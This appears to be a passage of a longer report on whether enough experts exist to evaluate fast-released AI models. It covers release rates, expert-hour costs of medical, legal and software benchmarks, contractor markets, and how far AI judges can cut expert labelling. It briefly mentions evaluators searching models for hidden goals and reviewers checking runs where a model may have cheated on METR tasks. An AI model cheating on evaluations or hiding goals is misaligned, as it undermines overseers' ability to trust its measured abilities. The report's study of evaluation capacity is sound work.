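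Fast feedback can teach a narrow visual skill even to pigeons. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, rewarded pigeons with food for correctly sorting images of breast tissue into benign and malignant. After about two weeks, the birds sorted about 85% of the images correctly, and they did nearly as well on new ones. When the task was to classify suspicious masses on mammograms, they memorised the training images but could not sort new ones. Testing them only on familiar images would have given the false impression that they had learned the skill.

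Medical schools have started to act on the idea that time is a poor measure of skill. The AAMC describes a growing number of programmes in which trainees move on once they have shown they can do a task safely, regardless of how many hours they have completed, so some may finish sooner and others later.

Evaluation projects can also train people on cases whose outcomes are already known. A hospital could show trainees old ECGs from patients who later had their arteries examined, and tell them immediately whether an artery was blocked. A law firm could use contracts that courts have since interpreted. Trainees get feedback in an afternoon that the original doctors and lawyers waited months or years for.

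This only works where there is a record of outcomes. Evaluators who look for hidden goals in models have no such record to practise on, so ten years on the job might teach them little about how often they are wrong.

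## Training times set against model releases

Between January and late September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together released a flagship model about every 19 days, while an American family doctor trains for at least 11 years. This difference is weak evidence of a shortage, because thousands of people finish their training every year. Long training leads to a shortage when the need for experts grows faster than a profession can respond.

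### Counting releases

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the 265 days from 1 January to 22 September, or about one every 19 days (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026). At that rate, the two companies would release about 135 flagships during seven years of legal training and about 210 during 11 years of medical training.

The article doesn't list its eight Anthropic models. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show nine launches in the period, or seven without the cheaper Sonnet models. For OpenAI, the community-run tracker endoflife.date lists six main launch dates, from GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February to GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, excluding separate launches of small, chat, audio, image and cybersecurity models. The average gap between launches across both companies is therefore 18 to 20 days, and at that rate 200 to 230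 flagships would appear during the medical training. Adding the 28 or more flagships that 新智元 counted from ten Chinese developers shortens the gap to about six days.

Even the date of a release can be unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, and general release followed on 9 July. GPT-6 Astra went first to customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it three days later to comply with a US export-control directive, and restored it on 1 July. A difference of a few weeks hardly changes an average over nine months, but it matters a great deal to an evaluator who has only days to test a model.

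### How much changes between releases

Counting releases gives a small revision the same weight as a major advance. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capability index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 on it. Opus 4.7, released ten weeks later, scores 155.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Of the nearly 60 models from 2026 in the index by 1 September, only four set a new high: GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

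Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. At this pace, a gain as large as the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 takes about 20 months. A law student would see about four such gains during training, and a future family doctor six or seven. It is uncertain whether the trend will last that long, but counting these large gains is a better way to describe the doctor's problem than counting all 210 releases.

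The index may exaggerate the change in fields such as medicine and law. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, which mostly cover mathematics and programming. Programs can check answers in those fields, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, but Epoch AI's conclusions held when it corrected for this.

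An overall score can also hide large changes in particular skills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. The score rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on a benchmark of freelance projects and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, but only from 61.5% to 66.1% on one test of office work. An evaluator could not have known from the version number which skills to reassess. Other releases mainly lower the price. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as matching Fable 5.1 on most work and costing 40% less to run than Opus 5.

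### Delay and throughput

Training time is a delay between starting and qualifying. Throughput is the number of people who qualify each year. If the intake is steady and nobody drops out, the two are connected by a simple rule:

people in training = entrants per year × years of training

Suppose 20,000 people a year start an 11-year training program. At any time, 220,000 are in training, and 20,000 qualify each year. If the program took three years, only 60,000 would be in training, but 20,000 would still qualify each year.

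When the number of training places is fixed, a longer programme produces fewer specialists a year. A hospital that can pay for 300 trainees produces 100 specialists a year from a three-year programme and 50 from a six-year one. This is a concern for American residencies. Shortening the programme or paying for more places would raise output.

At the latest annual rates and the current pace of releases, the United States gains on average about 1,800 doctors who have finished a residency, 58 cardiologists, and two or three medical toxicologists between one flagship model and the next. Most of them will treat patients, and many will replace colleagues who retire, so an AI developer can't count on hiring them. Still, a developer that needs 20 more cardiologists for its next model has a recruitment problem that has little to do with their 14 years of training, while one that needs 20 more toxicologists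 may have to wait or persuade people to leave other work.

### When the delay matters

The delay becomes serious if the need for experts outgrows a profession before a larger intake can qualify. Suppose oversight uses 1% of a profession's working hours and the need doubles every year. For scale, the 16,700 hours of grading in the earlier cardiology example would be about 1% of the yearly hours of a specialty with 1,000 full-time members. After t years, oversight would use

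share of hours = 1% × 2^t

This reaches 100% when 2^t = 100, which takes about 6.6 years. If universities admitted more students to an 11-year training today, the first extra students would still be more than four years from qualifying at that point.

Trouble would start well before 100%, because the profession has other work to do. A health service might struggle to give up even 10% of its doctors' hours. The results depend heavily on how fast the need grows:

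| Yearly growth in need | Years to reach 10% of hours | Years to reach 100% of hours | Share of hours after 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100% (doubling)** | 3.3 | 6.6 | 2,048% |
| **50%** | 5.7 | 11.4 | 86% |
| **25%** | 10.3 | 20.6 | 12% |
| **10%** | 24.2 | 48.3 | 3% |

If oversight needs 1% of the profession's hours today, that share would have to grow by at least 52% a year to reach 100% within 11 years, or by about 23% a year to reach 10%. The starting share has less effect than the growth rate. Even if it were only 0.1%, a need that doubled every year would reach 100% in ten years.

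If the need for expert hours doubles every year, even doubling a profession's membership overnight would delay the shortage by only one year. After 11 years the need would be 20 times the profession's present hours, which no plausible intake could supply. The only remedy would be to use far fewer expert hours for each model. Enlarging the intake makes more sense if the need grows by 25% a year, because after 11 years it would be about an eighth of the profession's present hours.

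Release dates give a rough guide to how fast the demand for expert hours is growing. 新智元 describes a widely shared graphic in which the average gap between OpenAI and Anthropic model releases fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026, which means about 60% more releases each year. At that rate, if every release took the same number of expert hours, demand would rise from 1% to 100% of the profession's hours in just under ten years, slightly before the first extra doctors could qualify.

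By then, though, the two companies would be releasing a new flagship roughly every four hours. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, has predicted one a day by early 2027, which is still far less often. A growth rate measured over three years is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast.

The number of expert hours needed for each release can also change. A hospital can reuse a set of ECGs with cardiologists' verdicts to test next month's model, so a minor revision may need little new expert work, but a model that starts giving advice on a new kind of illness may need a great deal. If the need grew from 1% of the profession's hours by, say, one percentage point each year, it would reach only 12% after 11 years.

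Long training makes a wrong forecast harmful in either direction. A government that wants more cardiologists for this work has to decide in 2027 how many it will need in 2041. If it underestimates demand, there will be too few evaluators for years. If it overestimates demand, it will have trained people for jobs that better techniques have made unnecessary, although patients could probably use the extra cardiologists.

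### What goes out of date

Most of what a cardiologist knows stays true for longer than any AI model stays in use. Doctors have known about Wellens' pattern since 1982, and a stress test is as dangerous for a patient who has it now as it was then. Medical knowledge changes, but usually over years.

Knowledge of a particular model can become outdated in weeks. 新智元 collected examples from developers' guides. Programmers used to tell models to check their work, but Claude Opus 5 does so without being told, and checks too much if told to. Opus 5.5 tends to return to questions it has already answered. Its default effort setting, which affects how much work it puts into an answer, is medium, while Opus 5's was high. An evaluator who compared the two models at their defaults could mistake the change in setting for a change in ability.

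Old test programs may also stop working. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the newest version of the company's programming interface rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform to close at the end of November 2026.

But much of the old work carries over. Lance Martin of Anthropic demonstrated a set of instructions written for Opus 4.8, which cost 2.45 cents per customer request. The same instructions cost 2.02 cents with Opus 5.5, and revising them lowered the cost to 1.83 cents. About 70% of the saving therefore came from changing the model alone.

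General knowledge of how AI systems fail probably stays useful even longer. Several generations of models have invented citations and given wrong answers that look right to reviewers. Since models tend to share mistakes, an evaluator who has found a weakness in one model has a good idea of what to try on the next one.

Keeping up with new models need not take an expert long. An expert who spent half a day learning how each new flagship model from Anthropic and OpenAI behaves would need about 77 hours a year to cover 19 flagships, or 5% of a full-time job. A cardiologist who evaluates only one chatbot would need much less time.

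How soon this knowledge loses value depends on how long people keep using the model. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports a model half-life of six weeks, based on figures from the software company Vercel. Most of the traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a model's use halves every six weeks, about 5% remains after six months.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows how quickly customers took up new models on its service, which routes requests to models from different developers. Four days after its release, Claude Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, accounted for 76% of its model family's use in June, although it was available for only about two weeks that month. Vercel's customers build software and use a service designed to make switching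 easy. A hospital that has to test and approve each model will probably switch more slowly.

People also don't always switch to the most capable model. The investor Tunguz found that models keep between just under 10% and about 40% of their customers into the fifth month, and that the average frontier model stays on top for 41 days. Yet he reports that models below the state of the art process 84% of the text on OpenRouter, a service similar to Vercel's. Many of these models cost a small fraction of what Fable 5 does. An evaluator who studied only the newest flagship models would miss most of what people on OpenRouter use.

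Older models also stay available to businesses for a long time. Anthropic generally promises at least a year, and GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026. ChatGPT users lose models sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and planned to remove it from ChatGPT in October, although programmers can still use it. A hospital that builds a tool on a model may therefore need people who understand that model long after most chatbot users have stopped using it.

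When a developer retires a model, users have limited time to test the replacement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI normally gives six months for its main models and three for specialised ones, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. If a hospital's specialists took ten weeks to approve a chatbot built on a Claude model, 60 days would be too short for them to repeat the work.

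Retiring a model also makes some research impossible to repeat exactly. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. A 2025 study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang comparing human and AI research ideas used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired that October.

Tests can go out of date faster than the expertise of the people who write them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI progress is outpacing evaluations. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, was released in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best model scored 0.37%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with extra software, according to 新智元.

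Rapid progress can raise the need for experts even if each new model is easy to learn about. Suppose specialists spend 2,000 hours writing a test. If it stays useful for two years, that works out to 1,000 expert hours a year. If models master each test in six months, the specialists have to write four every two years, which takes 4,000 hours a year. If models improve as quickly in a second subject, specialists have to write four more tests in the same period.

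## How many expert hours evaluation uses, and who supplies them

Published evaluation projects have typically used hundreds or thousands of expert hours. A comparison of grading methods in law took about 240 hours of lawyers' time, and METR's best-known study took about 2,500 hours of skilled technical work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers, says it pays its contractors $4 million a day, enough for about 40,000 hours. So expert time in general is easy to buy, but evaluation projects can still run short of experts because they need particular people, often several for each item, who are independent of the developer and allowed to see the material.

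### Writing criteria and grading answers

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. That averages about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician. If each conversation took an hour, the physicians spent 5,000 hours in total, or about half a working week each. Legal experts needed about three hours for each question in *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work in China. At that rate, HealthBench's criteria would have taken 15,000 hours.

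Physicians also helped check the grading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. At two minutes each, these would add about 2,000 hours. Even the higher total of 17,000 hours is a year's work for only eight or nine people. Developers can also reuse the criteria on later models and have an AI judge do the grading.

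In a smaller legal project, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge drafts that an AI model had written at three levels of quality. The drafts covered 30 tasks, such as revising a clause in a warrant agreement or preparing questions for jurors. The lawyers either scored a draft against a rubric or chose the better of two. They made 3,069 judgments in about 242 hours, or about eight hours per task.

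The researchers value this time at $48,500, counting $1,000 an hour for lawyers who took part through the pro bono programmes of two large firms and $125 an hour for lawyers recruited by the data company Snorkel AI. These rates imply that the large firms' lawyers supplied about 21 of the hours but 43% of the value.

Choosing between two drafts took the lawyers a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes to score one against a rubric. Their choices favoured the draft intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while their scores did so 54.2% of the time. But those drafts also tended to be longer. In a follow-up that reversed which draft was longer, the researchers estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better drafts. The lawyers may therefore have saved some of the time by judging drafts on their length.

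Other legal projects have had similarly modest costs. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on each of 649 questions and received $44.10 to $73.50 each per question, or about $86,000 to $143,000 in total.

### Why longer tasks cost more

Timing experts on a task usually takes more of their time than having them grade an answer. METR's measure of AI models by task length depends on human baselines, which are the times skilled people take on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The participants worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. At $150 an hour, the rate METR (2026) used in a later study to value skilled labour, their time would cost about $380,000.

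Nearly all of those hours went into 558 attempts at the longer tasks, because the other attempts were at tasks that take less than a minute. Only 286 of the 558 succeeded, so METR needed nearly nine hours of work for each success. It bases a task's length on the successful attempts alone. Some failures were weak evidence of a task's difficulty, because the pay scheme gave people a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task they were more likely to complete.

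Longer tasks are expensive both because each attempt takes longer and because more attempts fail. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, then

expert hours per task = successes needed × hours per attempt / success rate

The success rates below are invented, but METR's participants often succeeded less than half the time on the longer tasks.

| Length of task | Success rate | Hours for three successes | Cost at $150 an hour |
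|---|---|---|---|
| **1 hour** | 75% | 4 | $600 |
| **8 hours** | 40% | 60 | $9,000 |
| **40 hours** | 30% | 400 | $60,000 |

In this example, a task 40 times as long costs 100 times as much to measure.

METR's expanded suite has 31 tasks that it thinks would take people at least eight hours. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR has measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. At 60 hours each, measuring the other 26 would take 1,560 hours and cost $234,000, about what Mercor says it pays out every hour and a half. The missing measurements are therefore weak evidence that the world has too few programmers. METR may have lacked the money or time, or had trouble finding people willing to spend days on a test.

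But the expert hours needed could rise quickly. METR estimates that since 2023, the length of task that the best models can complete half the time has doubled every 131 days. If test tasks had to lengthen at the same rate, the hours needed to measure each one would increase almost sevenfold in a year, even if people's success rate stayed the same. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

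Human baselines can be reused, which spreads the hours they take across many models. METR had applied its original set of tasks to 33 models, so the 2,529 hours come to about 77 per model. Reuse saves less time when models master the tasks quickly, because the evaluator then needs new baselines after testing only a few models.

A security task in METR's suite shows why evaluators sometimes estimate how long a task takes instead of measuring it. METR researcher David Rein described the task in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Participants have to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint. This requires knowing the published attacks on MD5 and working out how to adapt them. Rein thought METR had only estimated the time for this task. One specialist can make an estimate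 fairly quickly, but measuring the time requires finding several specialists and paying each for hours of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacks valid measurements for 29% of its tasks and uses expert estimates instead.

An estimate also depends on which expert the estimator has in mind. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One problem took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer 5. Both were skilled programmers, but only the maintainer already knew the code.

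Even when a program scores the answers, people have to check the results. At METR, several people review runs in which a model may have cheated, and a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR says its capacity is limited, and its page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models it has not measured. A team that needed ten days per model could evaluate about 36 a year. At the 2026 pace of releases, that is enough to cover the flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not enough to also cover those from the ten Chinese developers.

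### How many experts each item needs

The number of hours also depends on how many experts judge each item. In HealthBench's own analysis, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the AI judge. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders.

This agreement is weak after correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa for pairs of physicians is just under 0.4, because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time and so would often have agreed by chance.

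Choosing different physicians would probably have made little difference. Physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

Clearer cases might reduce disagreement a little, so a project could save some expert time by supplying missing facts, such as the patient's age or current drugs. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Conversations about medically uncertain questions produced no more disagreement than others.

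Lawyers also disagree with each other. In Yang and colleagues' study, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the drafts. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had three people with legal training judge whether descriptions of AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers considered this too low for strong conclusions.

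A common way to save hours is to ask two experts and bring in a third only when they disagree. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the first two will disagree on 32% of yes-or-no questions. The project then needs 2.32 verdicts per question on average, and its final answers are right 89.6% of the time. A panel of five would be right 94.2% of the time but would need more than twice as many verdicts. The 1,800 answers in the earlier example would need about 4,200 verdicts with the first method and 9,000 with the panel. Adding experts improves accuracy less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

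*DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, had ten annotators with PhD-level training check 12 reports against a total of 3,695 criteria. Two annotators judged each criterion, and a third gave an opinion if they disagreed, so the work took at least 7,390 verdicts. At a minute per verdict, that is about ten expert hours per report. The annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.841), so they rarely needed the third opinion.

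Some projects skip these checks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how researchers grade open-ended legal answers, found several tests that reported agreement among AI judges but not between AI judges and people. Another project checked its grader on only three exam scripts, all of which had passed, so the check couldn't show whether the grader would notice a failing one. A test costs less without expert labels, but its users can't tell whether the grades are right.

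### The market for expert work

AI developers buy far more expert time than any of these projects used. In January, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Mercor had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year and was paying them about $2 million a day. The company said their pay averaged $86 an hour. By August, daily pay had passed $4 million, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Mercor now advertises an average of more than $95 an hour. All these figures come from Mercor.

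At $100 an hour, $4 million a day pays Mercor's contractors for 40,000 hours of work, the equivalent of 5,000 people working eight hours each. Working at the same time, 5,000 people would match the 2,529 hours in METR's study in about half an hour. If 30,000 people share the work equally, each does about 80 minutes a day, so most of them probably treat it as a side job.

This is a small amount compared with the size of the professions. If Mercor pays for 40,000 hours every day of the year, the annual total is 14.6 million hours, or about 7,300 full-time jobs. The United States has roughly a million doctors and 1.3 million active lawyers. Even if all the contractors came from these two professions, they would supply only about 0.3% of the professions' working hours. Other companies sell similar work, so the whole market is larger.

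Not all of Mercor's contractors have the expertise that oversight requires. The company has advertised jobs for lawyers and financiers, but also for football commentators and for bilingual speakers at $10 an hour. One contractor with a background in news and social-media marketing watched videos and transcribed what happened in them. Mercor also advertises a network of more than 5 million "domain experts", about 170 times the number of people it was paying in August. The company, which sells access to human expertise, argues that this expertise is the bottleneck for AI.

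Most of the work is meant to make models more capable. For example, contractors grade an AI's financial memos or legal briefs, and the model learns to write better ones. Mercor's published totals don't show how many of the hours serve oversight, and the two purposes overlap. A cardiologist who marks down a chatbot for recommending a stress test to the man with Wellens' pattern is both correcting a dangerous mistake and improving the product. Some of the work involves no checking of the model's output, such as when a banker writes an ideal memo for a model to imitate.

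If 1% of Mercor's hours went to oversight, oversight would get 400 hours a day, or 146,000 a year. On the higher estimate, HealthBench would use about six weeks' worth of those hours. A modest shift in what developers ask contractors to do could therefore provide the hours for many more evaluations of general medical or legal advice. However, developers' spending on capabilities makes experts more expensive for evaluators, who often have much smaller budgets.

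### How a large total can hide a shortage

The 40,000 hours come from people in hundreds of fields, and extra lawyers can't make up for a missing toxicologist. For example, a government might want to know whether a model gives dangerous advice about a rare class of poisons. If 1,000 specialists understand the subject and 10% are willing to take part, the government has 100 candidates. If 30% of those have worked for an AI developer with an interest in the result, 70 remain. If a fifth of those work for employers who won't let them sign a confidentiality agreement, 56 remain. If the material is classified and one in ten has a clearance, only five or six people can do the work.

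A panel of three for each item would use half of that group. The government could still finish a small project, but one resignation or illness might delay it. Doubling the pay might attract more volunteers, but it would not give them clearances, which take months to obtain.

Hiring by developers makes conflicts of interest more common. An expert who wrote example answers to train a chatbot shouldn't decide whether that chatbot is safe. As developers hire more experts in a small specialty, fewer independent ones remain to check the results. An evaluator can exclude experts who worked on the model and accept those who worked for competing developers, but the competitors' experts may have an interest in the model doing badly.

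Confidentiality also prevents experts from moving freely between projects. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models can't train on them. A security specialist who has seen the tasks could spoil the test by writing similar exercises for a developer. Doctors may have suitable cases in their hospital's records but no permission to show them to an AI company.

### What pay reveals

Mercor's daily payments doubled between January and August, while its advertised average rate has risen by only about 10%, from $86 to just over $95 an hour. At those rates, the number of hours it bought grew by about 80%. If experts were scarce in general, their pay should have risen sharply as demand grew, so these figures give no sign that Mercor was running out of professionals. However, the company may have changed the mix of people it hires, which would hide rising pay in particular fields.

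Pay is much higher in some specialties. Finance experts could earn up to $150 an hour on Mercor in January. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) say that labelling by an oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour and that some tasks take several hours. If three oncologists each spent two hours on an item at that rate, one item would cost $3,000, and a sample of 1,800 would cost $5.4 million. The same number of hours would cost about $1 million at Mercor's average rate. Unell and colleagues also note that developers need expert labels to check AI judges, so automated grading doesn't remove this expense.

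High pay doesn't prove scarcity, though. An oncologist may ask for $500 an hour because clinical work also pays well. The $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms is a value researchers assigned to donated time, so it doesn't show what that time would cost to buy. A better measure would compare what experts earn as evaluators with what they earn in their usual work. If oncologists turned down twice their normal pay while programmers accepted their usual rate, oncologists' time would be harder to buy.

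Long delays in filling well-paid projects would be stronger evidence of a shortage of experts. So would pay offers that kept rising without attracting more people, since pay would then no longer be what limits the supply.

### When volume overtakes reviewers

In one part of scientific publishing, output has already grown faster than experts could comfortably check it. Researchers post papers on the arXiv server before peer review, and volunteer moderators who know each field decide whether submissions are suitable. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv announced a limit of two papers a month for each submitter from 1 October, and called it a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

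At five minutes per paper, September's submissions would have taken about 3,400 hours to check, compared with 1,700 two years earlier. AI makes papers quicker to write, but a moderator still has to read enough of each one to decide whether it belongs on the server.

Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen more without the cap, but it affects only people who would have submitted at least three papers in a month, so it does little to limit growth from people who submit one or two.

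Tens of thousands of new scientists qualify every year, and many of them could moderate papers. But arXiv depends on how much time scientists will give for free, and paying moderators might bring in more of it. Its moderators also have to consider every paper, while an AI developer can reduce the work by evaluating only a sample of a model's answers.

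## How far AI can stretch the judgement of a few experts

AI can reduce the expert hours an evaluation needs, by anywhere from almost none to nearly all. An AI judge that makes as many mistakes as the model it grades can replace at most half of the expert labels. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A proof checker can save mathematicians months of reading, provided somebody confirms that the proof proves the right statement. All of these methods still need experts to set the standard and check whether the tool meets it.

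### How well AI judges agree with experts

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers in a night and is usually still available when the next model comes out, while human evaluators often are not. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, warns that adding newer models gets harder over time because the experts who graded the first ones become unavailable.

Developers usually defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites 85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers in pairs. On HealthBench, the AI judge agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. The blog post *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports only 64% to 68% agreement in fields such as dietetics and mental health, but these figures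 are second-hand.

AI judges may also miss differences that people notice. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with 15 chatbot users in India who rated answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The AI judges' scores were very stable and stayed within a narrow range. The users' scores varied more and depended more on completeness and subtle factual differences. The users were not doctors, so the study can't show whose scores were medically better.

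An AI judge can agree with experts on most answers and still be heavily biased. If it agrees with them on 85% of answers, its mistakes on the other 15% may all favour one model over another. It could overrate the first by 15 percentage points and underrate the second by 15, so its ranking is certain to be correct only when the models' true scores are more than 30 points apart, and the best models usually differ by a few points.

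Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the key for grading Claude Sonnet and several invented models, which they made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. The resulting ranking was badly wrong, because a model lost a point whenever it was right and GPT-4 was wrong.

### What correcting a judge can save

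An evaluator can correct this bias with a small number of expert labels. The judge grades a large set of answers, and experts grade a random part of it. The difference between their averages on that part is an estimate of the judge's bias:

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + (experts' average − judge's average on the shared part)

Suppose the AI judge passes 92% of 100,000 answers. On 1,000 answers that experts also grade, the judge passes 91% and the experts pass 95%. Adding this 4-point difference to 92% gives a corrected score of 96%.

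Dorner and colleagues proved how much this can save for pass-or-fail grades. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best possible result is

expert labels needed = (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without a judge

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model answers correctly. At least half of the expert labels then remain necessary, however many answers the judge grades.

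Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. A judge that assesses both right and wrong answers with 95% accuracy will reject 475 right answers and 475 wrong ones. Half of its 950 rejections are therefore mistakes, and only an expert can identify them.

In the earlier example, estimating an error rate near 5% to within one percentage point took about 1,800 expert verdicts. The table shows how far an AI judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers could reduce that number. The hours assume ten minutes per verdict.

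| Judge's error rate | Share of its rejections that are mistaken | Expert labels needed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No judge** | n/a | 1,800 | 300 |
| **10%** | 68% | About 1,350 | 225 |
| **5%** | 50% | About 1,000 | 167 |
| **2.5%** | 33% | About 650 | 108 |
| **1.25%** | 19% | About 390 | 65 |

The limit of one half does not apply in the last two rows, because the judge is more accurate than the model. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model can at best reduce the number of labels needed to an eighth. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model grades a weak one. Weak models matter too, since many businesses choose them for their price.

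Other assumptions matter less in practice. The proof covers answers chosen at random, but an evaluator could instead divide the answers into groups and sample from each group. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, adding a judge to this kind of sampling still rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half. Judges that give a probability instead of a pass or fail did somewhat better, but on MMLU and MT-Bench the saving stayed below half except when strong models judged clearly weaker ones. Earlier studies rarely found that a judge increased the effective sample size by more than 50%, which is equivalent to needing a third fewer labels.

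The proof also covers only methods that are right on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of false passes and false failures into the estimate. But somebody has to know those rates, and they may change with the next model.

Unell and colleagues reduce the number of expert labels needed to measure how reliable an AI judge is. Their method, Metric Match, has other AI models grade every answer. It then picks a subset on which the judge agrees with those models about as closely as it does on the full set, and experts label only that subset. This needed 32.5% fewer labels than choosing answers at random. In a medical example it saved $1,041.67, or about two hours of an oncologist's time at the highest rate they quote.

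All these calculations treat the expert label as the truth, so they don't count errors that no expert notices. The calculations also apply to human graders, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they are grading, their verdicts can save at most half of the expert labels.

### Writing experts' reasoning into the judge

Giving a judge the experts' reasoning as well as their verdicts can make it more accurate. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* how Forum AI, the company they work with, does this. Interviewers show senior practitioners real AI answers and ask which details led to their verdict and what would have changed it. Staff compare the interviews and write rules with examples. A second group of experts uses those rules to label answers. Engineers then adjust the judge without changing the rules. They stop when it agrees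 with the labels about as well as the experts agree with one another, or when it no longer improves.

For the man with chest pain, a cardiologist might explain that the shape of the T waves matters most when the patient feels well. A judge given that rule could mark down both a stress test and advice to go for a run. A rubric that only deducted points for the stress test would miss the advice to run.

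The company's first judges grade answers about the news. One sorts the sources an answer cites into six types, with an F1 score of 0.81 against the experts' labels, and identifies state-controlled outlets with a score of 0.97. Another classifies whether an answer is politically neutral, with a score of 0.86. The experts' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on source type, 0.69 on state control and 0.72 on neutrality.

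Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to build a source judge from a short task description. Agreement with the experts on which sources were bad, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 for the expert-guided judge, 0.30 for Codex's judge and 0.03 for Claude Code's. But the coding tools had no expert labels and only one round of revision, so the gap could come from the labels, the extra revision or the interviews. The guided judge was much weaker at rating the sources of a whole answer, where its scores correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'.

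Building such judges takes a lot of expert time at the start. Forum AI has conducted several hundred hours of interviews across several fields, and two experts labelled each of roughly 640 items for the source and neutrality judges. If a new field took 500 expert hours, the judge would have to replace 3,000 ten-minute verdicts before it saved any time. A chatbot with millions of users produces far more answers than that, but Forum AI has to recruit new experts and write new rules for each field.

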